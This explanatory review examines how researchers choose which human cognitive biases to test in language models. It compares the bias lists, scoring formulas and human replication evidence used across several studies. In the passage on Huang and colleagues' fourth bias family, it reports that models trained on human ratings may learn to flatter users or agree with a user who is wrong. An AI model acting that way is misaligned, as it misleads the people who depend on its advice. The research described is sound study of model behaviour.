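# Choosing which human cognitive biases to test in AI systems

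## What is a cognitive bias, and how is one tested in a language model?

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement or choice from a stated standard of correct reasoning. "Systematic" means that most of the mistakes go the same way, unlike ordinary errors in guessing a city's population, where some people guess too high and others too low. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced the idea in the early 1970s, and psychologists have since named close to two hundred biases. Researchers have recently begun to run psychologists' bias experiments on large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which write by predicting one piece of text after another.

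One cognitive bias is anchoring, the pull of a number on a later estimate. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which subjects watched a wheel of fortune produce a number between 0 and 100. Each subject said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group whose wheel stopped at 10, and 45 in the group whose wheel stopped at 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

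Tversky and Kahneman attribute the result to a heuristic, a mental shortcut that usually works but sometimes produces a bias. People start from the number at hand and adjust it, but they stop adjusting too soon. The shortcut is useful when the starting number is informative, as last year's sales are for estimating this year's, but it produces a bias when the number has no bearing on the answer, as with a number from a wheel.

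Calling the result an error requires a norm, which is the standard for judging an answer wrong. The standard can be logic, probability, expected value (the average payoff of a gamble over many plays) or consistency. Consistency is the least demanding of these. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports general agreement that rational choices should satisfy some elementary requirements of consistency. The wheel experiment uses this norm. The wheel carries no information about Africa, so the two groups should have given about the same estimates, and the experimenter can see the bias without knowing the true percentage.

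In other experiments, the norm gives an exact figure. Tversky and Kahneman gave people short personality sketches and asked how likely it was that each described an engineer rather than a lawyer. One group read that the sketches came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. For the other group, the numbers were reversed. By Bayes' rule, the odds after reading a sketch equal the starting odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the sketch. Both groups read the same sketches, so only the starting odds differed, and the first group's final odds should have been (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.4, times the second group's. Instead, the two groups gave nearly identical probabilities. They judged by how much each sketch resembled their picture of an engineer and ignored the make-up of the pool.

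A paradigm is the standard experimental set-up for producing and measuring one effect, and an item is one concrete question or scenario that applies it. In the usual paradigm for anchoring, people compare a quantity with a given number and then estimate the quantity. The question about African countries is one item. One effect can have several paradigms. Tversky and Kahneman also report an anchoring experiment in which high-school students had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. Their median answer was 2,250, while students who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students were not given an anchor and seem to have anchored on the first few steps of their own calculation. A test that uses only one paradigm can therefore miss other forms of the same bias.

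### The effects that recur

Nine effects come up often in work on language models. The definitions and most of the examples in the table come from Tversky and Kahneman and from two studies of language models, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) and *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025).

| Effect | Definition | Example |
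|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | A number met beforehand pulls an estimate towards itself | A wheel of fortune shifts estimates about the United Nations |
| Availability | People judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind | After a friend's story of an emergency landing, driving seems safer than flying |
| Representativeness | People judge how likely something is to belong to a class by how closely it resembles the typical member | People take a shy, tidy man for a librarian, although there are far more farmers |
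| Framing | Preferences shift when the description of the same facts changes | A patient prefers a surgeon with an 83% success rate to one with an 11% mortality rate |
| Loss aversion | A loss weighs more than a gain of the same size | A player takes a sure 100 coins over an 80% chance of winning 200 with a 20% chance of losing 50, which is worth 150 on average |
| Confirmation bias | People favour evidence that fits what they already believe and discount the rest | A patient who suspects flu asks for flu medicine, although the doctor sees signs of strep |
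| Sunk cost (escalation of commitment) | People carry on with a failing course of action because of what they have already put into it | A manager keeps funding a failing project that she approved herself |
| Overattribution (fundamental attribution error) | People explain behaviour by character and neglect the situation | An interviewer rejects an irritable candidate without asking whether something is wrong |
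| Interpretation bias | People read a good or bad meaning into an ambiguous event | A newcomer hears laughter in a room and takes it for mockery |

### From people to language models

The anchoring paradigm carries over to a language model with little change. In one item by Malberg and colleagues, the model plays a marketing manager at a telecommunications company who must decide how much of a budget to spend on promoting a new service package on social media. In the control version, the model chooses a percentage from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten. The treatment version adds only the feature that should cause the bias, a question before the choice about whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. Each version goes to the model as a separate request, so the answer to one cannot influence the answer to the other. Experiments on people usually need two groups to keep the answers independent,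 because a person who has seen one version remembers it.

A single answer from a model may be partly due to chance, because models normally choose each piece of text with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave the model each version of each item ten times at temperature 1.0 and averaged the answers. Malberg and colleagues instead used 1,000 items for each bias and set the temperature to zero, which makes a model return its most probable answer nearly every time. Repeating a question shows how consistently the model answers it, but only other questions can show that the effect extends beyond it. Kraishan therefore treats five items as five independent observations, regardless of how many answers the model gave to each.

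Both studies use a fixed scale of seven or eleven numbered options, mainly because free text is hard to score. Knipper and colleagues let the models answer freely. Their software searched each reply for the possible answers and checked whether the nearby words were positive or negative, a method that can misread replies. Numbered options also have a drawback, because models tend to favour certain positions in a list. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave opinion questions to three models, and all three picked the first-listed answer 77 to 79% of the time, compared with 36.8% expected by chance. A model with that habit can look biased or unbiased depending on where the biased answer is listed. Malberg and colleagues therefore reverse the order of the options in a random half of their tests.

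Many things besides position can change an answer, so Huang and colleagues define a bias as the difference between a model's answers to two versions. Suppose a model allocates 60% of the budget to social media after the prompt mentions the number 87. The number may have raised the answer, or the model may tend to allocate that much to social media anyway. Only its answer to the control version can distinguish these explanations.

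Knipper and colleagues instead write scenarios in which one answer is biased, as in the choice between surgeons. They then compute a bias resistance score, which is one minus the share of answers they classify as biased. A model that gives the biased answer to 30 prompts out of 100 scores 0.70. The score is easy to read, but it depends heavily on how answers are classified and on the assumption that nothing else in the scenario made the biased answer attractive.

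A test that compares a control version with a treatment version may still leave out a comparison that matters. People who use a model as an adviser usually talk to it before they ask for a decision, and they bring their own biases to the conversation. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, ran control and treatment versions under three conditions: with no earlier message from a user, after a neutral message, and after a message that expressed a bias. Compared with no message, the biased message increased the average size of the measured bias in six of eight models, all of them from 2024, but the neutral message also increased it in seven of the eight. For one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, the average size was 0.350 with no message, 0.436 after a neutral one and 0.401 after a biased one. In that model, having an earlier message increased the measured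 bias, and the biased content reduced part of that increase. Without the neutral condition, the increase might have been attributed to the user's bias.

### Scoring one item by hand

Kraishan turns the shift between the two versions into a signed bias score:

s = k × (mean treatment answer − mean control answer) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of answer options, and k is +1 or −1, depending on which way the bias shifts people's answers on that item. Dividing by n − 1, the largest possible shift, keeps the score between −1 and +1.

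The budget item, for example, has eleven options. Suppose a model answers the control version ten times, choosing option 4 eight times and option 5 twice, for a mean of 4.2. On the treatment version it chooses option 6 eight times and option 7 twice, for a mean of 6.2. The anchor of 87% is high, so people would move towards higher options and k is +1. The score is (6.2 − 4.2)/10 = +0.2, which means the average allocation rose from 32% to 52%, a fifth of the whole scale. The gap between the two groups in the wheel experiment, 25 against 45, was also a fifth of the scale, but that experiment compared the medians of a low-anchor group and a high-anchor group.

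The factor k is −1 when the human bias lowers the answer, so that a drop from control to treatment gives a positive score. For example, the control version of a framing item might give the share of projects that succeeded, and the treatment version the share that failed. People rate the same record less favourably in the second version, so k is −1 if higher option numbers stand for better ratings. A negative score always means that the model moved against the human pattern. If the mean answer to the treatment version of the budget item had been 3.2, the model would have moved away from the anchor and the score would have been −0.1.

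An average of signed scores can hide biased answers, because +0.3 on one item and −0.3 on another cancel out. Researchers therefore also report the average absolute score, which ignores the sign, but chance alone makes it larger than zero. Malberg and colleagues included a mock model that chose options at random. Its signed scores averaged about zero on every bias, but its average absolute score was 0.54, compared with an average of 0.36 for the twenty real models. A large absolute score may therefore reflect erratic answers as much as bias.

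Those two figures come from a different formula, which in its most common form divides the shift by the larger of the two answers. If a model chooses option 2 in the control version and option 4 in the treatment version of a seven-point question, the size of the shift is 0.33 by Kraishan's formula and 0.5 by Malberg and colleagues' formula. Scores from the two studies therefore cannot go into the same ranking.

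A high score in either study does not mean that the answer itself was bad. Kraishan describes bias as susceptibility to a feature of the prompt that should make no difference, and does not judge either answer on its own. For example, 52% may be an excellent share of the budget to spend on social media. The test is valid only if the added feature really is irrelevant.

### Why researchers have to choose

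A popular infographic, the Cognitive Bias Codex, lists 188 biases, and nobody has tested them all in a language model. Fewer than 188 of them are distinct. Malberg and colleagues worked through part of the list, found negativity bias on it twice, and judged selective perception too similar to confirmation bias to need its own test. They also saw no clear way to test a language model for some entries, such as the placebo effect. The evidence for the entries is also uneven, and Knipper and colleagues point out that some effects do not yet replicate robustly in people.

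Good items also take a lot of work to write. Knipper and colleagues worked with psychologists to write 20 to 40 scenario templates for each bias by hand, for a total of 220 across eight biases. At that rate, the full list would need between 3,760 and 7,520. Running the tests costs little by comparison. Malberg and colleagues spent about $794 on model access for their whole project, which covered 30,000 tests and twenty models. To reduce the writing, they had a model fill in the details of templates they had designed, and they found flaws in only three of the 300 tests they checked by hand.

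However, checking the details does not protect against a fault in the design. Their loss-aversion test offers a choice between a sure gain of some amount a and a gamble with an even chance of gaining λ × a or losing a, where λ is any number above 2. The gamble's average payoff is (λ − 1) × a/2, which exceeds a only if λ is above 3, but they describe the gamble as the more profitable option on average. If λ is 2.5, the gamble is worth 0.75a, so a model that takes the sure gain has made the better choice by expected value, yet the test counts that choice towards loss aversion. Someone has to check the norm behind every test this carefully, and few teams could do that for 188 tests.

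More tests also mean more false findings. At the usual 5% significance threshold, 188 tests of a model with no biases would still produce about nine.

The choice of which biases to test matters because companies and public bodies already use models to support decisions in hiring, law, health care and finance, where one model may advise thousands of people and repeat the same bias in each case. If the tests leave out the biases that arise in that work, a model can pass them all and still give bad advice.

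## How have researchers narrowed the list?

Researchers who test language models for cognitive biases have chosen lists of three to thirty-two biases. Some set criteria that a bias must meet, and some count how often publications mention it. Others sort biases into families and test some from each, or pick a few that cover a theory or suit a particular task.

### Stated criteria

Knipper and colleagues give the most explicit criteria. They exclude a bias if it is a specific effect of a broader mechanism, if researchers have not yet replicated it robustly, or if its cause is theoretically irrelevant to language models. Among the rest, they look for the biases most common in critical judgement and decision-making. They also want the set to reflect four abilities that matter in high-stakes work: assessing uncertain values, inferring cause and effect, attributing intent or emotion, and estimating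 probabilities.

They support each of these points with a single citation. For broader mechanisms, they cite Tversky and Kahneman's 1983 paper on the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. For weak replication, they cite a 2004 paper by Peter Ayton and Ilan Fischer on the gambler's fallacy (after a run of reds, black seems more likely) and the hot-hand fallacy (a player who has just scored several times seems more likely to score again). For causes irrelevant to models, they cite a 2020 paper by Itiel Dror on bias in expert decisions. The claim about which biases are common comes from a 2016 review of medical decisions by Gustavo Saposnik and colleagues, and the four abilities come from a 2015 study in which Carey Morewedge and colleagues trained people to be less biased.

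Knipper and colleagues use the criteria to choose eight biases: anchoring, availability, confirmation bias, framing, interpretation bias, overattribution, representativeness and "prospect theory bias". Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between risky options, has several parts, including a tendency to give small probabilities too much weight. Knipper and colleagues define prospect theory bias so narrowly that in practice they test only loss aversion.

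Knipper and colleagues state their criteria in two short paragraphs and do not publish a list of candidates or a decision on each one. Readers therefore cannot tell why sunk cost is missing, although psychologists have studied it since the 1970s and it obviously affects decisions about failing projects. The researchers may have considered it a special case of loss aversion, or they may have found it too rare in medical decisions. Overconfidence and hindsight bias, the feeling that an outcome was predictable all along, are also missing without explanation. Two teams applying these criteria in good faith could easily produce different lists.

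Knipper and colleagues call their eight biases "a holistic characterization of cognitive bias in LLMs", but they write in their limitations section that they deliberately kept the set small. They add that including more biases, especially ones specific to a field, could make the observed trends more robust.

Limiting the list to eight biases let the researchers test each one at length. Anchoring and representativeness have 40 scenario templates each, availability and framing have 30 each, and the other four have 20 each. Software filled in each template 25 different ways. It then produced every scenario at five levels of detail, from little more than the bare question to a version with extra, truthful background, for a total of 27,500 prompts. The team ran the prompts on 45 models, including 20 at four temperatures each, and collected 2,887,500 answers.

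The share of biased answers, averaged over the eight biases, ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model from Alibaba. The newest of the 45 models date from spring 2025, so the figures are for an older generation of models.

The biases differed about as much as the models did. The average bias resistance score was 0.88 for confirmation bias and 0.47 for representativeness. Each bias counts for an eighth of a model's average, regardless of how many templates it has, so a list with more biases that models resist well, like confirmation bias, would have raised every model's average. Prompting advice also depends on the bias. Between the barest and the fullest prompts, resistance to availability bias rose from 0.72 to 0.87, but resistance to overattribution fell from 0.67 to 0.54.

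### Publication counts

Malberg and colleagues looked for the biases most relevant to managers' decisions by counting publications. On 6 March 2024, they searched Google Scholar for each of the 188 names on the Cognitive Bias Codex. They counted a publication if it mentioned the name of the bias along with "decision" or "decision-making", and had "management" or "managerial" in its title. They ranked the names by the number of results and planned to keep the top 30.

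The team dropped five entries. It found no clear way to test a language model for three of them: prejudice (1st, with 16,800 results), the placebo effect (9th) and essentialism (19th; the belief that members of a category share some hidden nature). The other two, selective perception (12th) and the second entry for negativity bias (33rd), overlapped with biases already on the list. The team replaced the five with entries further down the ranking, so the final list reaches 35th place.

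This procedure has an advantage over Knipper and colleagues' criteria because anyone can repeat it. Malberg and colleagues report the search query, the counts and the reason for each exclusion.

The search counts names, though, and some names have other meanings. Conservatism came second with 10,600 results. As a cognitive bias, it means changing one's mind too little when new evidence arrives, but the word can also mean a political outlook or an accounting principle. The search also undercounts effects with longer names. The framing effect came 27th with 451 results, but a search for that exact phrase misses articles that use only the word "framing". Representativeness and overconfidence are not in the top 35.

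The cut-off is also imprecise, since the entries ranked 30th to 35th had between 293 and 316 results, and a search on another day could have ranked them differently. Malberg and colleagues acknowledge that mentions in publications "may not be a perfectly reliable indicator for relevance", and they invite others to write tests for the more than 150 biases they left out.

Requiring a usable test removed few biases, partly because Malberg and colleagues were willing to adapt existing tests. The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, and psychologists usually measure it by comparing people's predictions with their actual completion times. A language model has no completion times of its own, so the team instead asks it to set aside time for a project, with and without the information that similar projects overran. They count the model as biased if this information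 increases its allotted time too little. For the endowment effect, the tendency to ask more for something one owns than one would pay to buy it, they tell the model that it owns an asset and ask for the lowest price it would accept. A team that excluded biases whose cause a model may lack could have dropped both.

Malberg and colleagues built 200 scenarios from 25 industry groups, with eight management jobs in each. They wrote five tests for each bias in each scenario and ran them all on their twenty models. Every model showed significant bias on at least some of the thirty biases, and most average scores were in the same direction as human bias. For two biases, the average scores were strongly in the opposite direction. These were status quo bias, the tendency to prefer the existing state of affairs, and the disposition effect, the tendency to hold on to investments that have lost value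 while selling those that have gained.

A high rank in the publication count did not mean a strong effect in models. Information bias, the habit of seeking information that cannot affect the decision, had the largest average score, 0.54, but ranked 16th in the count. In-group bias, survivorship bias and the framing effect followed, all at 0.41. In-group bias ranked 34th and framing 27th, so if the team had stopped at 25th place, they would have excluded two of the four strongest effects. The method did not fail, since the ranking was meant to find relevant biases rather than strong ones, but the cutoff, a round number chosen in advance, did affect how biased the models appeared.

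The two studies also disagree about model size. Knipper and colleagues found that larger models generally resisted bias better, with most of the improvement among the smaller sizes, while Malberg and colleagues saw no clear relation between size and bias. The different lists of biases may be part of the reason, but the studies also used different models, questions and scoring formulas, so nobody can attribute the disagreement to the lists alone.

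### How one count spread

Malberg and colleagues' tests are public and ready to run, and other researchers have since built on them. The Google Scholar search has therefore influenced several later studies that didn't do their own count.

Kraishan chose six of the thirty biases "on theoretical grounds". Anchoring represents numerical estimates, and availability and confirmation bias represent judgements driven by belief. Framing, loss aversion and escalation of commitment cover how a choice is set up. The six cover a sensible range, but Kraishan could choose only from the biases that remained after the count.

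Weerasekara and colleagues chose nine biases: anchoring, availability, the bandwagon effect (following the majority), confirmation bias, framing, in-group bias, loss aversion, the planning fallacy and status quo bias. They required each bias to have given a reliable signal in Malberg and colleagues' results. They also required established psychological links between some of the biases, because they wanted to know whether one bias in a user could bring out another in the model. They name three such links: framing with loss aversion, loss aversion with status quo bias, and optimism with the planning fallacy. However, optimism bias is not one of the nine.

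Choosing biases that models have already shown makes sense in a study of what increases or reduces bias, because a test that detects no bias would be no use in such a study. But this selection means that results from the nine biases can't be used to estimate how biased models are in general. Similarly, a doctor comparing two treatments recruits people who are ill, but would not use the same group to estimate how common the illness is.

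The choice of the nine biases also affected what Weerasekara and colleagues could find. The planning fallacy was the only bias that consistently grew in all eight of their models when a biased user message came first. It ranked 30th in the publication count and is not among Kraishan's six.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of where models' biases come from, reuses all thirty biases and adds two from earlier work. It adds them because they became more apparent after finetuning, the further training that follows a model's first stage, and because they differed between the models under study. This again selects biases by known results, which is reasonable for a study of how training changes bias. The paper describes the thirty as ranked "by frequency of citation", but the original count covered only search results with management in the title. A reader who learns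 of the list from this paper could easily mistake it for a ranking of the most important biases in psychology.

### Families of biases

Huang and colleagues first sort biases into four families by the mechanism thought to produce them, then divide the families into eleven categories. A category qualifies only if it allows a controlled manipulation and has a norm for judging the answers. For sunk cost, for example, the norm is that money already spent should not affect the decision, and for overconfidence it is that stated confidence should match accuracy.

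The researchers chose one existing dataset for each family rather than writing new questions. The four datasets are Malberg and colleagues' tests, CoBBLEr, BBQ and BiasMonkey.

| Family | Categories | Questions used |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement and decision | Base rates and probabilistic reasoning; anchoring; sunk cost; status quo and omission | Malberg and colleagues' management scenarios |
| Information processing and salience | Availability; framing; familiarity (repeated statements seem truer); misperception of randomness | CoBBLEr: comparisons in which the order of the items, or their popularity, may sway the choice |
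| Social and belief-related | Confirmation bias; overconfidence | BBQ: questions about people that invite a stereotype when the facts do not settle the answer |
| Response and interaction-induced | Response formation (agreeing, wordiness, positivity, flattering the user) | BiasMonkey: opinion questions with changes to the order or wording of the options |

Only the fourth family is new. Huang and colleagues attribute it to the models' training, particularly reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers that get high ratings. If raters like long or agreeable answers, the model may learn to be wordy or to agree with a user who is wrong. A researcher who started from a list of human biases could miss these tendencies.

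Some biases in this family resemble human ones, although Huang and colleagues say that the family has no direct counterpart in human thinking. A bias that comes from a model's training can still resemble a human one. Survey researchers have long known that people tend to agree with statements and that the order of the options affects their answers. Weerasekara and colleagues cite the BiasMonkey paper as evidence that models reproduce biases typical of human survey respondents.

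A larger problem is that the questions do not match the categories. The social family consists of confirmation bias and overconfidence, but BBQ tests for stereotypes about traits such as age, race and religion. In the judgement family, the paper lists base-rate neglect and the conjunction fallacy as part of Malberg and colleagues' dataset, but neither is among the dataset's thirty biases. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark lacks confirmation bias and availability, although both are categories in their scheme. The eleven categories are best read as a list of what a full study might cover, while the results describe four datasets.

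Some of those results seem to support the grouping. When Huang and colleagues added an instruction meant to counter the bias, the models became much less sensitive to an option's position, improving by 40.5 points on the response family's measure. Accuracy rose by 5.9 points in the social family, barely changed in information processing and fell by 4.4 points in judgement. If all biases worked the same way, the same kind of instruction would probably help with all of them. But each family had its own questions and most had their own measure, so the differences may come from the datasets.

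Huang and colleagues also tried to correct bias inside two models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They compared a model's internal activity on prompts that encouraged a bias with its activity on prompts that discouraged it, and subtracted the difference as a correction while the model answered. The judgement and information-processing families needed a stronger correction than the other two, which the team takes as a sign of two underlying clusters. Their own checks weaken that interpretation. A correction learned from one family reduced the share of biased answers in another family by 0.13, almost as much as the 0.14 reduction in its own. Even random corrections reduced bias, and the learned ones did only 1.6% better. The families may be a useful way to spread tests over different kinds of behaviour, but these experiments do not establish that they have separate causes.

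### Sets built around a theory or a task

Researchers can use economic theory to sort biases into those that affect preferences and those that affect beliefs. In the standard theory, a rational person has consistent preferences, which follow expected utility (the average value of the outcomes to that person, weighted by their probabilities), and updates beliefs by Bayes' rule. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, chose sixteen questions from psychology and economics, six about preferences and ten about beliefs. They made sure to include the three biases that the economist Nicholas Barberis considers most important in financial markets: prospect theory preferences, overextrapolation (reading too much into limited data) and overconfidence.

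One of the preference questions, from Kahneman and Tversky, has two parts. In the first, a person receives $1,000 and then chooses between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000 or nothing. In the second, the person receives $2,000 and then chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. The final outcomes are the same in both parts: a sure $1,500, or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. But most people take the sure amount in the first part and the gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same every time, while Llama 3 70B always chose consistently across the two parts.

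The division into preferences and beliefs mattered because models answered the two kinds of question differently. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten belief questions rationally, but on five of the six preference questions it mostly gave the answer that people give. Across the twelve models, newer and larger ones tended to become more rational on beliefs and more human-like on preferences. Researchers who tested only beliefs would have concluded that progress was removing the biases, and would have missed the opposite trend in preferences.

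The set's weakness is that it tests each effect with only one question, except neglect of sample size, which has three. A model's result on anchoring, for example, comes from repeating one question many times. The models date from 2022 to 2024, so the pattern may no longer hold.

Researchers can also choose biases to suit the task a model performs. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, study models that look up documents before they answer. They matched three biases to features of that task: anchoring to the order of the search results, sunk cost to a record of unsuccessful earlier work, and confirmation bias to a hypothesis the model receives at the start. It is easy to see why each bias is relevant to this task, but the set is of little use to someone whose model screens job applications.

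### Where the lists agree

The table shows the biases that appear in at least two of the seven lists. The column for Huang and colleagues shows their categories, including those they did not test. The table leaves out *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* because its column would repeat Malberg and colleagues' column.

| Bias | Knipper and colleagues | Malberg and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Bini and colleagues | Weerasekara and colleagues | Kraishan | Xiao and Yu |
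|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Confirmation bias | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Framing | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Availability | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Loss aversion | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Sunk cost (escalation of commitment) | | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Representativeness, including base-rate neglect | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| Status quo bias | | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | | |
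| Overattribution | ✓ | ✓ | | | | | |
| Overconfidence | | | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| Misperception of randomness, including the gambler's fallacy | | | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| Bandwagon effect | | ✓ | | | ✓ | | |
| In-group bias (favouring one's own group) | | ✓ | | | ✓ | | |
| Planning fallacy | | ✓ | | | ✓ | | |
| Hyperbolic discounting (impatience when a reward is near, patience when it is distant) | | ✓ | | ✓ | | | |

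Many biases appear on only one list. Only Knipper and colleagues include interpretation bias, and only Bini and colleagues include ambiguity aversion, the dislike of gambles with unknown odds. Eighteen of Malberg and colleagues' thirty biases appear on no other list, including hindsight bias, the halo effect (one good quality influences how other qualities are judged) and the illusion of control.

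Anchoring and confirmation bias are on all seven lists. Framing, availability and loss aversion are on five each, and representativeness is on three. But Weerasekara and colleagues and Kraishan could choose only from Malberg and colleagues' thirty biases, so their agreement with that list adds little evidence. Without their two lists, framing, availability and loss aversion are on three each, the same as representativeness and sunk cost.

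Representativeness seems to have been dropped because of its publication count. It did not reach the top 35 in the Google Scholar search, so researchers who later drew on the results could not select it from them. Yet Knipper and colleagues' models were more susceptible to it than to any other bias they tested. An omission in one widely used dataset can therefore cause a series of studies to miss a weakness.

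The remaining five lists are not fully independent either, because much of the field goes back to Tversky and Kahneman. Knipper and colleagues cite the pair for the definitions of five of their eight biases, and seven of Bini and colleagues' sixteen questions come from the pair's papers. The agreement on anchoring partly reflects the fame of one 1974 article. Anchoring's appearance on seven lists is therefore weaker evidence of its importance than seven independent assessments would be, though this is no reason to doubt the effect itself.

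Even when a bias has a full row of ticks, the papers can test it in quite different ways. For confirmation bias, Knipper and colleagues describe a patient who suspects flu and must decide which medicine to ask for. Bini and colleagues use a logic puzzle in which the solver picks the cards that could show a rule to be false. Xiao and Yu give a model a wrong hypothesis and see whether it still finds the right answer in a set of documents. Tests of anchoring vary just as widely. Malberg and colleagues mention a number before asking for an estimate, while Xiao and Yu change which document comes first on a page of search results, with no number involved. A model could pass one of these tests and fail the other, so a researcher who includes anchoring still has to choose which kind to test.

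## How firmly must an effect replicate in people before it is worth testing in a model?

One way to choose between kinds of test is to prefer those whose effects psychologists have repeatedly found in people. Knipper and colleagues exclude any bias that is "not yet robustly replicated", but they do not say how many replications, or how large an effect, would count as robust.

The clearest evidence comes from direct replication, which repeats a study with the same method on new participants. Conceptual replications, which test the same idea with a different method, are harder to interpret because a failure may be due to the new method and a success to some other effect.

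Published studies alone are a poor guide to whether an effect will replicate. Journals prefer significant results, and researchers can try several analyses and report only the one that produced such a result. In the Reproducibility Project, researchers repeated 100 psychology studies and published the results in 2015. Of the 97 studies that had originally found a significant effect, 36% did so again. The rate was 50% in cognitive psychology and 25% in social psychology, and lists of cognitive biases draw on both fields.

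### What one repeat adds

Suppose that a quarter of the effects psychologists test are real. Suppose a study has a 50% chance of detecting a real effect (a power of 0.5) and a 5% chance of giving a significant result when the effect isn't real. Of 1,000 tested effects, 250 are real and 750 are not. On average, 125 of the real effects and 37.5 of the others will give a significant result, so 77% of significant results (125 out of 162.5) come from real effects.

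The same calculation is shorter in odds:

odds after a significant result = odds before × (power / false-positive rate)

The odds that the effect is real start at 1 to 3. The first study multiplies them by 0.5/0.05 = 10, which makes them 10 to 3, a probability of 77%. If a second study with a power of 0.9 also succeeds, it multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.05 = 18, which makes them 60 to 1, a probability of about 98%.

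A failed replication multiplies the odds that an effect is real by the chance of missing a real effect, divided by the chance of finding nothing when there is no effect. With a power of 0.9, this ratio is 0.1/0.95, which lowers the probability from 77% to 26%, almost exactly what it was before the original study. With a power of 0.5, the probability falls only to 64%. A small study that fails to find an effect is therefore weak evidence against it.

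The 5% false-positive rate assumes that researchers fix their analysis in advance and report whatever they find. If flexible analysis raises the rate to 20%, the effect is only 45% likely to be real after the first study. A successful repeat with a power of 0.9 raises this to 94%, provided that the researchers preregistered it by publishing their method and analysis plan before collecting data.

How likely the effect was to be real before any study also matters. If a surprising effect starts with a 5% chance of being real, one significant study with a power of 0.5 and a 5% false-positive rate raises that chance to only 34%, and a strong replication then raises it to 90%. These figures don't measure the effect's size, and a real effect may still be too small to matter.

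### What the large projects found

A convincing replication needs high statistical power, which many-laboratory projects achieve by having dozens of teams run the same experiment and pool their data. The first such project, Many Labs 1, repeated 13 effects with 6,344 people at 36 sites (Klein, Ratliff et al., 2014, *Investigating Variation in Replicability*). Ten effects replicated consistently, one received weak support and two did not replicate.

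Both failures came from studies in which people merely saw a symbol. In the original experiments, a glimpse of the American flag made people more conservative, and a faint picture of banknotes made them more supportive of the existing social system. The original effect sizes, measured as Cohen's d, were 0.50 for the flag and 0.80 for the banknotes, and the repeats gave 0.03 and −0.02. Cohen's d is the difference between two group means divided by the spread (standard deviation) of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

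The effects that matter for lists of cognitive biases replicated better. In the framing experiment, people chose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. They tended to choose the programme that would save 200 for certain when the options described lives saved, but more of them gambled when the options described deaths. The effect replicated at about half its original size. In the sunk-cost experiment, people imagined having a ticket to an important football game on a freezing day, and were slightly more likely to go if they had paid for the ticket than if it had been free.

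The sunk-cost effect was significant at only half of the 36 sites, but the others may have missed it because their samples were too small. Many sites had about 100 participants, which gives a study roughly a one in four chance of detecting an effect of 0.27. A researcher who saw only a few of these sites might have dropped sunk cost from the list, although the pooled evidence for it is very strong.

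The second project, *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), was larger and its results were less encouraging. It repeated 28 effects with 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories. Each participant took part in about half of the experiments. Reviewers approved the methods before data collection began. Fifteen of the effects replicated. The median effect size was 0.60 in the original studies and 0.15 in the repeats.

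The table gives the results that bear most directly on judgement and choice.

| Effect | What people did | Original d | Repeat d | Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Estimated four quantities after receiving a high or low number | 0.93 | 1.17 to 2.42 | Many Labs 1 |
| Overattribution | Judged a student's real opinion from an essay whose position someone else had assigned | 2.47 (Americans), 0.74 (Japanese) | 1.82 | Many Labs 2 |
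| False consensus | Made a choice in a supermarket scenario and estimated how many others would do the same | 0.99 | 1.18 | Many Labs 2 |
| Less-is-better | Rated the generosity of an expensive scarf or a cheap coat that cost more | 0.69 | 0.78 | Many Labs 2 |
| Gambler's fallacy, looking back | Guessed how often a man had rolled dice before they saw him roll | 0.69 | 0.61 | Many Labs 1 |
| Framing, gains and losses | Chose between disease programmes | 1.13 | 0.60 | Many Labs 1 |
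| Framing, discounts | Decided whether to travel 20 minutes to save the same sum on a cheap or a costly item | 0.88 | 0.40 | Many Labs 2 |
| Sunk cost | Decided whether to use a ticket in freezing weather | 0.23 | 0.27 | Many Labs 1 |
| Tempting fate | Judged the chance of being called on in class after skipping the reading | 0.39 | 0.18 | Many Labs 2 |
| Incidental anchoring | Forecast sales of a phone with a high or low number in its name | 0.30 | 0.04 | Many Labs 2 |

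The original figure for discounts is converted from the odds ratio. The two anchoring figures are not comparable, because the original study averaged correlations over 15 questions, while the replication compared separate groups on each of four questions. For the distance from San Francisco to New York, the gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor groups was smaller in the replication (about 1,140 miles) than in the original study (about 1,400 miles).

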